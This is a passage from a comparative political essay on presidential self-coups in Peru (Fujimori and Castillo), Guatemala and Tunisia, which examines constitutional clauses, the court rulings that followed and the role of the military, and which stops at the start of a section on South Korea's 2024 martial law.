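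That last article is circular, because a president's authority to issue orders came from the 1979 constitution and could not be used to cancel the parts that limited it. The constitution let a president dissolve the Chamber of Deputies only after the deputies had brought down three cabinets, and never during a state of emergency. The deputies had not brought down any. No one was allowed to dissolve the Senate. The Commission concluded that Fujimori had broken the rules on both chambers, and noted that the constitution listed this conduct among the grounds for impeaching a president.

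Peru had ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which requires states to report which rights they suspend, but the decree was vague about rights. A member of the UN Human Rights Committee complained that neither the address nor the decree indicated which rights the government had suspended. Peru's ambassador named four articles of the covenant in a letter of 12 June, more than two months after the decree.

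Fujimori then removed judges by decree. According to the Commission, he dismissed 13 Supreme Court justices and all eight members of the constitutional tribunal on 9 April, and 130 more judges and prosecutors on 23 April. The 23 April decree also barred them from challenging their dismissal in court. For some weeks nobody could obtain habeas corpus. Security forces twice stopped the wife of Alan García, Fujimori's predecessor, from filing a petition for him.

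### A rival president and the Organization of American States

Members of Congress met in private, declared the presidency vacant and on 21 April swore in Máximo San Román, Fujimori's first vice president. San Román had a much better claim to the office than Fujimori under the 1979 constitution, but he controlled no ministries, police or soldiers and never governed.

The public supported Fujimori. The Lima polling firm Apoyo found that 71 percent supported the dissolution of Congress and 89 percent the restructuring of the judiciary, and that his approval rose from 53 percent in March to 81 percent in April. Conaghan (2005), in *The Permanent Coup*, points out that most supporters of the coup also wanted new elections and a congress, but Fujimori planned to hold a plebiscite on his actions and then rule alone until 1995.

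Foreign governments changed that plan. In a 1991 resolution, the members of the Organization of American States (OAS) had committed to meet whenever democracy suddenly broke down in one of them. Their foreign ministers met on 13 April, called for the immediate return of democratic institutions and sent two missions to Lima. President George H. W. Bush warned Fujimori by telephone that American aid was at risk. Some of Fujimori's own ministers, who had to deal with foreign lenders, also resisted. At an OAS meeting in the Bahamas on 18 May, Fujimori promised to hold elections for a "Democratic Constituent Congress", which would write a new constitution and serve as the legislature until July 1995.

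The OAS accepted this. Conaghan is right to consider it a poor bargain, because it left the man who had closed Congress in charge of restoring it. Two of the large traditional parties, García's APRA and Popular Action, boycotted the election of 22 November 1992. Fujimori's alliance won 49 percent of the vote and 44 of the 80 seats. Nine days before the election, a group of officers under a retired general, Jaime Salinas Sedó, tried to overthrow him and restore the old constitution, and the government arrested them.

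The new constitution strengthened the presidency, replaced the two-chamber Congress with a single chamber, and let a president serve two consecutive terms, which the old constitution had forbidden. Voters approved it in October 1993 with 52 percent in favour. Fujimori had promised not to use the coup to arrange his own re-election, but he ran again in 1995 and won with 64 percent of the vote.

In the years that followed, a loyal majority in Congress dismantled the checks in its own constitution so that Fujimori could run for a third term. Critics called this period a "permanent coup," a phrase Conaghan adopts. Bermeo calls this slow kind of takeover executive aggrandizement, and in Peru it followed directly from the sudden kind. It ended in November 2000, when Fujimori resigned from a hotel in Tokyo two months after a leaked video showed Montesinos bribing a member of Congress.

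### How well the defence holds up

In a July 1993 speech to the new Congress, Fujimori defended his 1992 self-coup as an exceptional decision, taken on his sole responsibility, to correct dangerous defects in the political system (Congreso de la República, 1993). He said the alternative was an accelerating slide into anarchy and chaos.

On 12 September 1992, five months after the coup, police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder and leader of the Shining Path, and the movement never recovered. Many Peruvians thought this had proved Fujimori right on the insurgency. But the detectives belonged to a small intelligence unit that the previous government had set up in March 1990. They found Guzmán by patient surveillance, including searching a household's rubbish, and needed none of the powers that Fujimori had seized. Early in 1991, with Congress open, the same unit had already found a house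 where Guzmán had been living. The coup also brought no quick relief from the violence. In July 1992 a car bomb in Miraflores, a wealthy district of Lima, killed 25 people.

Fujimori's defenders have a stronger case on the trials. Decree Law 25475, issued in May 1992, kept the identities of judges in terrorism cases secret, which protected them from murder, and the courts quickly convicted thousands of suspects. But the police could hold a suspect for 15 days without access to a lawyer. The government later pardoned several hundred people who had been wrongly convicted, and after 2003 the state had to retry Guzmán and many others because their first trials had been so defective. The decree also removed forced disappearance from the penal code, which did a great deal to protect soldiers but didn't help defeat the guerrillas. The government made it a crime again in July 1992.

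Fujimori's complaint that Congress obstructed him is weaker. Congress gave him its legislative power for 150 days and then repealed ten of his 126 decrees, which is roughly a legislature's normal role. Inflation had fallen by a factor of more than fifty while Congress was open. Fujimori did face a real problem that is common in presidential systems, because he had three years left to serve and his party held less than a fifth of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies. He could have bargained for votes, as minority presidents elsewhere do, but he plainly disliked doing so.

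The coup's popularity is the hardest part of the defence to dismiss. Cameron and Jaramillo accept that the coup was not wholly incompatible with popular sovereignty, since voters later had several chances to reject Fujimori and did not. The first polls, taken when soldiers had only just left the newsrooms, are weaker evidence of support than his 64 percent of the vote in 1995. Still, public approval of a decision does not replace the means to reverse it later. When support for Fujimori fell at the end of the decade, Peruvians had no independent court, prosecutor or electoral authority left to act on it.

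Cameron and Jaramillo also suggest a motive that Fujimori did not mention. They write that he had authorised the Barrios Altos massacre, knew he was in legal danger and wanted impunity for himself and his military allies. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, but later events fit it. The new Congress did not reopen the Senate's inquiry into the massacre, and in 1995 it passed an amnesty for the soldiers.

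### The judgments of 2007 and 2009

In November 2007, 15 years after the coup, Peru's Supreme Court convicted Juan Briones, the interior minister in 1992, of rebellion and kidnapping and sentenced him to ten years in prison. He also had to compensate people including Jorge del Castillo, who was prime minister by then, according to *Ten ex-ministers sentenced for 1992 "Auto Coup" ahead of Fujimori trial* in Peruvian Times. Nine other former ministers received suspended four-year sentences as accomplices, the Archdiocese of Baltimore reported in *Peru's Supreme Court convicts Cabinet ministers*. The ministers had approved the decree, but the court did not accept it as a defence.

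Fujimori never stood trial for rebellion, because Chile had extradited him for other crimes. In April 2009 a special chamber of Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him to 25 years for the killings at Barrios Altos and La Cantuta university and for two kidnappings. Soldiers had abducted nine students and a professor from La Cantuta in July 1992, and had seized one of the two kidnapping victims, the journalist Gustavo Gorriti, from his home just after the coup. The judges stated that none of the 29 victims in the Barrios Altos and La Cantuta cases had any link to the Shining Path. They also ordered prosecutors to charge General Hermoza with rebellion.

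The 2009 judgment shows that the people around Fujimori used the emergency as cover for murdering civilians, and that they began doing so while Congress could still question the government. It does not disprove that Peru faced an emergency.

Fujimori's government dismissed 1,117 congressional employees at the end of 1992 and denied them any appeal to the courts, as it had done with the judges it dismissed. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of 257 of the employees, in a case Wrape summarises in *Dismissed Congressional Employees*.

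### Guatemala: Serrano's eight days

Fujimori's success attracted imitators. The political scientist Maxwell Cameron notes in *Democracy and Authoritarianism in Peru* that within a few years presidents had threatened a self-coup in Bolivia, considered one in Brazil and attempted one in Guatemala.

Jorge Serrano had governed Guatemala since January 1991 with only 18 of the 116 seats in Congress. By the spring of 1993 his alliance with two larger parties had collapsed, and crowds were protesting against higher electricity prices. On 25 May he announced that he was dissolving Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, suspending dozens of articles of the constitution and censoring the press. He called the decree "Temporary Norms of Government". He argued, much as Fujimori had, that corrupt politicians were blackmailing the executive and that drug traffickers were about to capture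 the state. He ordered the Supreme Electoral Tribunal to hold an election for a constituent assembly within 60 days.

The Constitutional Court ruled against Serrano the same day and declared his decree void. Nobody had filed a petition, but the judges reasoned that they could act on their own initiative because defending the constitutional order was the court's essential function. A few days later, when Serrano had not complied, they asked the ministries of defence and the interior to enforce the ruling. The generals, who until then had been able to treat the matter as a dispute among civilians, now had to decide whether to enforce it.

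Fujimori had escaped international isolation by promising a constituent assembly, and Serrano had planned from the beginning to do the same. But the electoral tribunal, under its president Arturo Herbruger, refused to organise the election. Without the tribunal, Serrano had no credible way to hold a vote, so he could not present his rule as temporary.

The army high command at first went along with Serrano, and the security forces surrounded public buildings and the homes of several officials. Ramiro de León Carpio, the state's human rights ombudsman, slipped away from his house and denounced the coup. Newspapers defied the censors. Business leaders, who had some sympathy with Serrano's attack on Congress, turned against him when the United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade privileges. They joined unions, parties and civic groups in demanding a return to the constitution.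 On 1 June the military leadership announced that Serrano was leaving office, and he went into exile, eventually in Panama.

His vice president, Gustavo Espina, then claimed the presidency with some support from the army. The Constitutional Court ruled that Espina had taken part in the coup and could not become president. On 5 June Congress elected De León Carpio. He led Herbruger by 64 votes to 51 in the first round and won the second unopposed.

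Guatemala's institutions did well, but their power was limited. The court could annul a decree but could not remove a president, and the outcome depended on officers who took a week to decide. Serrano's complaint about Congress was also partly true. Many Guatemalans thought their legislators corrupt, and constitutional reforms under the new president cut short the terms of the whole Congress. Only 21 percent of voters turned out to elect a new one in August 1994. That April, gunmen had killed Epaminondas González Dubón in his car in front of his family. He had presided over the Constitutional Court during the crisis, but the killing may have had more to do with his vote to extradite an army officer to the United States.

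### Peru again: Castillo's two hours

Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and union leader, won the presidency in 2021 by about 44,000 votes over Keiko Fujimori, Alberto's daughter. She spent weeks alleging fraud. His party won 37 of the 130 seats in Congress, and the opposition almost immediately began trying to remove him.

Under Peru's 1993 constitution, Congress can remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", an undefined term, if two thirds of its members agree. The president can dissolve Congress if it has refused its confidence to two cabinets, but must then call an election within four months. President Martín Vizcarra used this power in September 2019 on the debatable theory that Congress had in effect refused its confidence by going ahead with appointments his government had asked it to stop. The Constitutional Court upheld the dissolution in January 2020. A later Congress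 removed Vizcarra for moral incapacity that November.

By December 2022 Castillo had survived two attempts to remove him and faced a third. Prosecutors had also accused him of leading a criminal organisation inside the government, which he denied. Congress was due to vote on the afternoon of 7 December. The opposition needed 87 votes, and only 73 members had voted to open the debate, so he had a good chance of surviving again.

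Shortly before noon, Pedro Castillo appeared on state television and, with shaking hands, read a statement announcing that he would "temporarily" dissolve Congress, set up an "exceptional emergency government" and rule by decree law until a new Congress with the power to write a constitution could meet. He imposed a night curfew and declared a reorganisation of the judiciary, the prosecutor's office, the board that appoints judges and the Constitutional Court. Apart from the curfew, the measures were nearly the same as those Fujimori announced in 1992.

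Castillo's supporters had a better case on obstruction than Fujimori's. Congress had begun trying to remove him within months of his inauguration, and it had passed a law limiting when a president could ask for a vote of confidence. His lawyers could cite Vizcarra's dissolution of Congress in 2019 as a precedent. But even on a generous count, Congress had not refused its confidence to two of Castillo's cabinets. Vizcarra had called an election under the existing rules and left the courts alone, whereas Castillo announced that he would govern without a legislature, change the constitution through a process it did not provide for and take control of the judges who would have reviewed his decision. Congress's one-sided hostility explains his desperation, but it did not give him the legal power to take these steps.

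The attempt failed at once. Ministers resigned, some within minutes. The president of the Constitutional Court called it a coup. The armed forces and the police said in a joint statement that they would not obey orders contrary to the constitution. The national police chief later testified that Castillo telephoned him after the address and ordered him to close Congress and arrest the attorney general, and that he refused. Congress brought forward its session and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions, about two hours after he had begun to speak. His announcement had given the opposition the votes it lacked. He left the palace by car for the Mexican embassy, but his police escort drove him to a police station. That afternoon Vice President Dina Boluarte took the oath as president.

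The constitutional order survived, but many people in the poor southern highlands saw the removal as Lima's revenge on the president they had elected. Protests spread, and on 14 December Boluarte declared a nationwide state of emergency. The next day soldiers shot ten people dead in Ayacucho. Nobody had died in the self-coup attempt itself, but about fifty people died in the unrest that followed.

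### Castillo's conviction and appeal

In November 2025 a chamber of the Supreme Court sentenced Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 34 years, mainly for rebellion. Peruvian law defines rebellion as an armed uprising, and Castillo argued that he had read out a speech and nobody had taken up arms. The judges convicted him of conspiracy to commit rebellion instead. The court had much less difficulty with the rebellion charge in Briones's case, because there were tanks in the street in 1992.

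The change of charge has become the weak point of the verdict. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court's permanent criminal chamber admitted the appeals. It also ordered prosecutors to explain when and on what basis they had dropped conspiracy from their preliminary investigation, as Romero Calle reports in *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente* (2026). If they had dropped it, the defendants may never have had a proper chance to answer the charge they were convicted of. Romero Calle expects the chamber to annul the conviction and order a new trial. The Rio Times stresses in *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict* (2026) that the chamber has not ruled.

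The Supreme Court has been slow to handle Castillo's appeal. The appeal reached the court on 7 January 2026, according to a statement by Castillo in Crónica Viva's *Pedro Castillo pide declarar ante la Corte Suprema* (2026). A hearing planned for September did not go ahead after a judge withdrew. On 7 December, the fourth anniversary of his arrest, the chamber announced that the parties were still submitting evidence and it had not set a date, as Chávez Cardoza (2026) reports in *Pedro Castillo*. Two of the former ministers convicted with him, Aníbal Torres and Willy Huerta, remain free until a higher court confirms their sentences, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026).

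Castillo has been in prison throughout. He cites an opinion by the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention that his detention is arbitrary. In August 2026 the Constitutional Court and the ordinary courts both rejected petitions for his release, as Vega Lavado (2026) reports in *Pedro Castillo seguirá preso tras el rechazo de recursos*. Keiko Fujimori has been president since July.

An annulment would turn on how prosecutors framed the case. It would not make the dissolution lawful.

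### Why one succeeded and two failed

Cameron's *Latin-American Autogolpes* (1998) contrasts Fujimori's re-election with Serrano's humiliating exile, although similar events had led to both self-coups. Cameron and Jaramillo later concluded that a president needs substantial popular support as well as military backing to carry out a self-coup. Castillo's failure, a few months after they published, is consistent with that.

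| | Fujimori, 1992 | Serrano, 1993 | Castillo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 71 percent for closing Congress | Broad opposition within days | 44 percent for closing Congress, 53 percent against |
| Armed forces | Agreed in advance | Went along at first, then withdrew | Refused within hours |
| Institutional response | Congress named a rival president after 16 days | Constitutional Court annulled the decree the same day | Congress removed him in about two hours |
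| Result | Stayed until 2000 | Exile | Prison |

Popularity probably mattered less than the table suggests. The Institute of Peruvian Studies polled Peruvians about Castillo after he had failed, whereas Apoyo polled them after Fujimori had won, and people tend to think better of a success. Even so, 44 percent agreed with Castillo, and Congress was less popular than he was. He also lost before anyone could measure public opinion or organise a demonstration. Public support may matter most in the aftermath. It helped Fujimori survive the first months, when foreign governments were pressing him and some of his own ministers had doubts.

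The three cases differ more sharply in whether the president had secured the military's agreement in advance. Fujimori had chosen his army commander and arranged the operation before he announced it. Castillo seems to have made his announcement first and sought support from soldiers and police afterwards. Serrano had enough military cooperation to begin but no firm commitment, and a week of pressure from judges, businesses and the US government ended that cooperation. Guatemala is the best evidence that institutions can change the outcome, because the army there, unlike in either Peruvian case, was still undecided when the court ruled.

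How fast institutions respond to a self-coup depends partly on the military's position, so speed is only partly a separate cause of the outcome. Peru's constitutional tribunal did not annul Decree Law 25418 in April 1992, but troops had occupied the court buildings, and Fujimori dismissed all the tribunal's members within four days. Castillo's Congress could vote in two hours because nobody had locked its members out. A fast response can also fail, as it did in Russia, the third country in Cameron's *Self-Coups* (1998). When President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament on 21 September 1993, the Constitutional Court ruled against him the same night and parliament voted to replace him. Two weeks later army tanks shelled the parliament building, and Yeltsin stayed in office.

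## Tunisia 2021: suspending parliament under an emergency article

On the night of 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia announced on television that he was dismissing the prime minister, suspending parliament for thirty days and taking over all executive power. Saied, a former lecturer in constitutional law, cited Article 80 of Tunisia's 2014 constitution, whereas Fujimori had cited no emergency article when he closed Peru's Congress. Article 80 let a president take exceptional measures but required parliament to keep sitting.

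### The deadlock and the missing court

Tunisians wrote the 2014 constitution after the uprising that drove out the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in 2011. It divided executive power between an elected president, who dealt mainly with defence and foreign affairs, and a prime minister who answered to parliament. Its drafters expected the two to quarrel. Under Article 101, either could take a dispute about their powers to a Constitutional Court, which had to rule within a week, according to Constitute Project's *Tunisia 2014* (2014).

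The Constitutional Court never opened. A law of December 2015 gave it twelve judges, four of them chosen by parliament, but each of those four needed a two-thirds majority, and in six years the parties agreed on only one. In 2019 Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that supports democratic institutions, published a report on the court's absence, *Les effets de l'absence de la Cour constitutionnelle pendant la législature 2014-2019*. In the spring of 2021 parliament voted to lower the threshold to three fifths. Saied refused to sign the bill because, he said, the constitution's deadline for creating the court had expired years earlier. Parliament passed it again in May, and he still did not sign. The parties deserve most of the blame for the court's absence, but Saied blocked it just when it had a real chance of being created.

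Saied had won the presidency in 2019 with 73 percent of the vote and without the backing of a party. The largest party in parliament, the Islamist Ennahda, held only 52 of the 217 seats. Its leader, Rached Ghannouchi, was the speaker. Saied had picked Hichem Mechichi as prime minister in 2020, but Mechichi came to rely on Ennahda's votes. In January 2021 parliament approved a cabinet reshuffle, and Saied refused to swear in the new ministers, alleging conflicts of interest. Article 101 assigned such disputes to the Constitutional Court, but the court did not exist, so the dispute lasted six months, into the worst weeks of the pandemic.

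### Article 80, clause by clause

| What Article 80 required | What happened in 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|
| An imminent danger to the nation's institutions, security or independence that also hampers the normal functioning of the state | Saied pointed to the unrest, the pandemic and the paralysis of government |
| Consultation with the prime minister and the speaker | Saied said he had telephoned them; Ghannouchi denied it |
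| Notice to the president of the Constitutional Court | Nobody held that office |
| A public statement announcing the measures | Saied made a televised address |
| Measures that guarantee a return to normal as soon as possible | On 24 August 2021 Saied extended them "until further notice" |
| A parliament in continuous session, which the president may not dissolve | Saied suspended parliament at once and dissolved it eight months later |
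| No motion of censure against the government | Saied dismissed the government himself |
| After thirty days, a right for the speaker or thirty members to ask the Constitutional Court whether the circumstances are still exceptional, with a ruling within fifteen days | There was no court to ask |

Saied's case was strongest on the danger clause. On 8 July the health ministry announced that the health system had collapsed, and on 25 July protesters attacked Ennahda's offices in several towns. A fair-minded judge could have found that the state was struggling to function normally. It is harder to see an imminent danger to the nation's institutions, because the institution Saied complained about most was parliament, one of the bodies the article was meant to protect.

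The clearest clause in Article 80 requires parliament to remain in continuous session while the emergency measures last. Saied argued that the constitution barred him from dissolving parliament but not from suspending its work, and that Article 80 allowed "any measures" the circumstances required. *Saied Grab of Power Between Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Legitimacy*, in the HKS Student Policy Review, describes him as using the article's ambiguities as cover, but there is little ambiguity on this point. A suspended parliament is not in continuous session, and a general permission to take measures can't sensibly override a specific rule in the next paragraph. When Ghannouchi went to the parliament building in the early hours of 26 July, soldiers kept him out.

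Dismissing Mechichi was also hard to reconcile with the article's text. It bans censure motions against the government during an emergency, which makes sense only if the drafters expected both the government and parliament to stay in place. Mechichi did not contest his dismissal, and announced the next day that he would hand over power to whomever the president chose.

The review clause would have mattered most on 24 August, when the thirty days were running out. Ghannouchi was plainly willing to use it, since he had called the suspension a coup on the first night, and so were more than enough members of parliament. But the Constitutional Court, which would have heard their application, did not exist. Impeachment also depended on the court. Under Article 88, two thirds of parliament could accuse a president of gravely violating the constitution, but only the court could remove him.

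### The leaked memo

On 23 May, two months before the suspension, the London-based news site Middle East Eye described a leaked memo that proposed taking power through Article 80, in *Top secret Tunisian presidential document outlines plan for 'constitutional dictatorship'*. The memo, dated 13 May and addressed to Saied's chief of staff, Nadia Akacha, recommended that Saied call the National Security Council to his palace, announce the use of Article 80 in front of Mechichi and Ghannouchi, and not let them leave. The palace's telephone and internet lines would be cut. Troops would deploy at the entrances to cities, and the police would put a list of politicians and businessmen under house arrest. To make the plan popular, the memo suggested suspending bills, loan repayments and taxes for thirty days and cutting the price of fuel and basic goods by 20 percent.

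Reports about the memo's authenticity conflict. The North Africa Journal's *Tunisia Islamists demand probe into 'coup plot paper'* (2021) called it unverified and said the presidency had dismissed it as a fake. A follow-up article, Middle East Eye's *Tunisia*, reported that Saied had confirmed it was genuine but denied planning a coup. In the remarks it quotes from the news site Arabi21, however, Saied only complained that people were blaming him for a letter he had received. This confirms that someone sent him the memo, but not who wrote it or what he thought of it. A source close to his advisers told Middle East Eye that people around the president had been discussing the plan since April but had not given it to him directly.

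Many people did not take the memo seriously. Four days before Saied acted, *Tensions in Tunis*, by the analysts Robert Uniacke and Ryan Craig, still discussed it in connection with conspiracy theories.

Saied's actions on 25 July broadly resembled the memo's plan. He used Article 80, announced it on television and sent troops to parliament, but he did not hold Ghannouchi at the palace or suspend bill payments. The memo would have kept Mechichi in office, because lawfully removing a prime minister required a vote in parliament. On this point it followed the constitution more closely than Saied did. The memo also proposed that General Khaled Yahyaoui run the interior ministry. The press reported on 26 July that Saied had given him the job, but someone else held it by the end of the week.

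The memo is fairly good evidence that, before the July riots and the collapse of the health system, people with access to Saied's office were thinking of Article 80 as a way to take power. If so, the emergency may have been more an opportunity to carry out the plan than the reason for it. The memo does not prove, however, that Saied had made up his mind in May.

### The case for Saied

In July 2021, Tunisia had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates in the world, and its hospitals were running short of oxygen. The economy had shrunk by almost 9 percent in 2020. Parliament had done little to earn respect. On 30 June, a member struck Abir Moussi, the leader of an opposition party, during a session. The audit court had found illegal funding in the 2019 election campaigns, and parliamentary immunity could protect members from prosecution until Saied lifted it.

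Tens of thousands of people celebrated on the night of 25 July, despite a curfew. A poll by the Tunisian firm Emrhod Consulting a few days later found 87 percent in favour of President Kais Saied's decisions. The Tunisian General Labour Union, by far the country's most powerful civic organisation, also supported them at first. Health workers vaccinated more than half a million people on a single day in August, which many Tunisians saw as a sign of a working government.

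Supporters could also argue that the constitutional rule Saied broke had already stopped working. He and the prime minister were deadlocked, and the court that should have settled the matter did not exist because the parties now complaining had failed to create it.

But the constitution offered Saied another option, which he did not try. Under Article 99, a president could ask parliament to hold a vote of confidence in the government. If the government lost and parliament could not agree on a new one within thirty days, he could dissolve parliament and call an election. A president who requested two such votes in one term would be considered to have resigned if the government won both. Saied could have asked once without risking his own position, and the government was so unpopular that it might well have lost.

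The measures also fit the stated reasons badly. Four days before the suspension, while parliament was still open, Saied had already put the army's medical service in charge of the pandemic response. The vaccination drive needed staff and doses, many of them donated from abroad, neither of which required suspending parliament. Corruption was another stated reason, but one of the first members arrested after losing his immunity was Yassin Ayari, a critic of Saied who had called the suspension a coup.

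### Why observers disagreed about the word "coup"

In October 2021 the Middle Eastern politics magazine MERIP (2021) listed "constitutional coup", "self-coup" and "military-backed coup" as labels then in use for the events. Others avoided the word "coup". Their hesitation was partly reasonable, because Article 80 was a real provision, the suspension had an end date, and no Tunisian court could give a ruling for outsiders to cite. A self-coup also has to be illegal. On 25 July everyone could see the crisis, but many people had not read the clause that was the evidence of illegality.

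Ennahda was the main loser, so people who distrusted Islamist parties were inclined to judge Saied's move leniently. Commentators in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates welcomed it as a blow to political Islam, and Greece's foreign minister supported it. The White House declined to make a legal finding on whether it was a coup. It had a reason to wait, because American law restricts aid after a coup.

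Saied's later decrees convinced most outside observers that he had carried out a self-coup. After he took the power to legislate in September, a group of organisations wrote in Human Rights Watch's *End of Democracy in Tunisia* (2021) that he had implicitly abrogated the constitutional order. By the first anniversary, Carnegie Endowment's *Tunisia's President Has Reversed Nearly a Decade of Democratic Gains* (2022) called the events a self-coup without qualification. The label also fits the first night, because the suspension broke the continuous-session clause. Observers who waited for later evidence wanted to learn what Saied intended, but the clause was written so that a breach could be identified without knowing the president's intentions.

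### From thirty days to a new constitution

Saied extended the suspension on 24 August 2021 without a new end date. On 22 September he issued Decree 117, which let him legislate by decree. It kept the constitution's preamble and its chapters on general principles and rights, along with any other provisions that did not conflict with his measures, much as Fujimori's decree had done in Peru. According to the African Court's *Belgheith v Tunisia* (2022), it also barred anyone from asking a court to annul the president's decrees and dissolved the provisional body that had been checking draft laws until the Constitutional Court could open. A week later Saied appointed a new prime minister, Najla Bouden, who answered to him.

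In December, Saied announced a timetable for a referendum and elections without consulting the parties or national organisations, according to *Tunisia*, a briefing by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. On 6 February 2022 he dissolved the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversaw the appointment and discipline of judges. In late March, more than half the members of the suspended parliament met online and voted to annul his exceptional measures. Saied dissolved parliament the same day. Article 80 explicitly forbade this, so he cited Article 72, which describes the president's role in general terms and gives no power to dissolve parliament. The justice ministry then opened an investigation into the members who had taken part in the online session.

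On 1 June he dismissed 57 judges and prosecutors for alleged corruption and for obstructing terrorism cases. In August an administrative court ruled in favour of reinstating 49 of them, and the justice minister responded by preparing criminal cases against the dismissed judges.

Saied had appointed a committee under Sadok Belaid, a well-known jurist who had once taught him, to draft a new constitution, but the official gazette published a different text on 30 June. Carnegie Endowment (2022) described it as "one man's document" and noted that nobody knew who had written the final version. Belaid disowned it within days. He warned that some of its articles could "pave the way for a dictatorial regime" (TRENDS MENA, *Charter can lead to a dictatorship*). The published text weakened parliament, split it into two chambers, and contained no procedure for impeaching a president. Its Article 96 kept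 the emergency power but removed the thirty-day review by the Constitutional Court.

Voters approved the constitution on 25 July 2022, the first anniversary of the suspension, with 94.6 percent in favour. Most of the opposition boycotted the referendum, which had no minimum turnout, and only 30.5 percent of registered voters took part. The yes votes came from under 29 percent of the electorate and do not show the kind of support that the street celebrations had suggested a year earlier. Because of the boycott, nobody can tell how many of the rest were opposed, indifferent or tired of politics. When Tunisians elected the new parliament that winter, turnout was about 11 percent.

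### The judgment of the African Court

Ibrahim Belgheith, a Tunisian lawyer, challenged the decrees in October 2021 at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. Tunisia had allowed individuals to bring cases there directly since 2017. Belgheith asked the court to order the repeal of six decrees, but not to award him money. The six included those that dismissed the government, suspended parliament and let Saied legislate.

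Tunisia's lawyers argued that decrees issued under the constitution could not violate human rights, and that Belgheith had no mandate to speak for the Tunisian people. They also argued that the case infringed national sovereignty, and that he should have gone to a Tunisian court first. The judges answered that Tunisia had accepted the court's authority voluntarily, which was itself an exercise of sovereignty, and that no Tunisian court had the power to hear the case. Tunisia submitted nothing on whether there had been an imminent danger or whether the measures were justified.

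The court ruled unanimously against Tunisia on 22 September 2022, exactly a year after Decree 117. It found that Tunisia had violated Belgheith's right to be heard, because the country's constitutional court existed in law but had never been set up. It also found a violation of the right to take part in public affairs, which governments may restrict in a crisis only by lawful procedures and in proportion to a legitimate aim. The judges were willing to accept that the decrees were meant to restore the normal working of the state, but they found no evidence of an imminent danger or that Saied had consulted the prime minister and the speaker. He was also required to inform the president of the constitutional court, which was impossible because there was no such court. The government had not shown that it had considered anything less drastic than suspending an elected parliament.

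The court's argument from proportionality is stronger than its arguments about notification and danger. If a president may not use Article 80 until he can notify the head of the Constitutional Court, then no Tunisian president could have used it lawfully even against an invasion, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended that. The finding on danger depends partly on Tunisia's silence, so it shows that the government failed to prove an emergency, not that there was none. Oddly, the court quoted only the opening paragraph of Article 80 and never mentioned the best argument available, which is that the article requires parliament to remain in continuous session.

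In Belgheith's case, the African Court gave Tunisia two years to repeal the decrees, return to constitutional democracy and set up an independent constitutional court. Saied's new constitution had taken effect before the ruling, and when the two years ran out Tunisia still had no constitutional court. On 7 March 2025 the government withdrew the declaration that let individuals and non-governmental organisations sue it directly in the African Court. It gave no official reason, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025). The withdrawal took effect a year later and does not stop cases filed before then, according to a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2025). A Tunisian bringing a case like Belgheith's today would have to go through the African Commission, which makes recommendations and can refer cases to the court.

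### The 2024 election and the conspiracy trials

Saied won a second term on 6 October 2024 with about 91 percent of the vote, on a turnout of under 29 percent. The electoral commission, whose members he had appointed since 2022, allowed two opponents to run, one of whom was in prison. It defied an Administrative Court order to admit three more candidates. Nine days before the vote, the new parliament stripped that court of jurisdiction over election disputes.

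By then much of the opposition was in prison. In February 2023 police had begun arresting politicians, lawyers and businessmen whom prosecutors accused of plotting against the state. The charges included conspiracy against state security, membership of a terrorist organisation and attempting to change the form of the state. The defendants denied them. In April 2025 a court in Tunis handed down sentences of up to 66 years. An appeals court reduced the longest to 45 years that November, and on 3 September 2026 the Court of Cassation, Tunisia's highest court, rejected the final appeals of 34 defendants. allAfrica's *Tunisia Court Upholds Long Sentences in Mass Trial of Opposition Figures* (2026) lists some of the terms:

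- 20 years for Issam Chebbi, Jawhar Ben Mbarek, Ghazi Chaouachi and Ridha Belhaj
- 12 years for Nejib Chebbi, the 82-year-old leader of the National Salvation Front, the main opposition alliance
- 10 years for Noureddine Bhiri of Ennahda, whose name had been on the leaked memo's list for house arrest

Saied has defended the prosecutions as a matter of national security and has called some of his opponents "traitors" and "terrorists", according to ABC News' *Tunisia's top court upholds opposition convictions in a state security case* (2026). Defence lawyers complained that they had only three days' notice of the final hearing, and Amnesty International called the case politically motivated. These objections do not prove that every defendant was innocent, but the verdicts are weak evidence of a plot because the judges worked under a president who had dissolved the council that protected judges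 and dismissed 57 of their colleagues, partly for obstructing cases of this kind.

In a separate conspiracy trial in July 2025, a court sentenced Ghannouchi, who was already in prison on other charges, to 14 years. It sentenced Nadia Akacha, who had left Saied's service in 2022 and moved abroad, to 35 years in her absence.

The public relief of 2021 has largely gone. On 20 August 2026, hundreds of people marched in Tunis against what they called "one-man rule" (Reuters, *Tunisia opposition protests against president amid economic discontent*, 2026). Opposition factions that had long refused to work together were discussing a common front (Africa Intelligence, *With Saïed weakened, opposition looks to unite again*, 2026). On 17 October, thousands joined a march over living conditions and political restrictions that Dominican Republic Post called the largest in years (*Thousands rally for biggest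 protest in years against Tunisia's Saied*, 2026). Saied remains in office. In early December he visited the tomb of Farhat Hached, a union leader, to mark the anniversary of his murder in 1952, and toured the markets of Tunis (Fethi, *Kaïs Saïed rend hommage au martyr Farhat Hached et visite les marchés*, 2026).

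## South Korea 2024: martial law reversed within hours

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, saying he had to protect the constitutional order from "anti-state forces". The speaker of the National Assembly climbed over a fence and reached the chamber, whereas soldiers in Tunisia had kept the speaker out of parliament. Two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

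### Article 77

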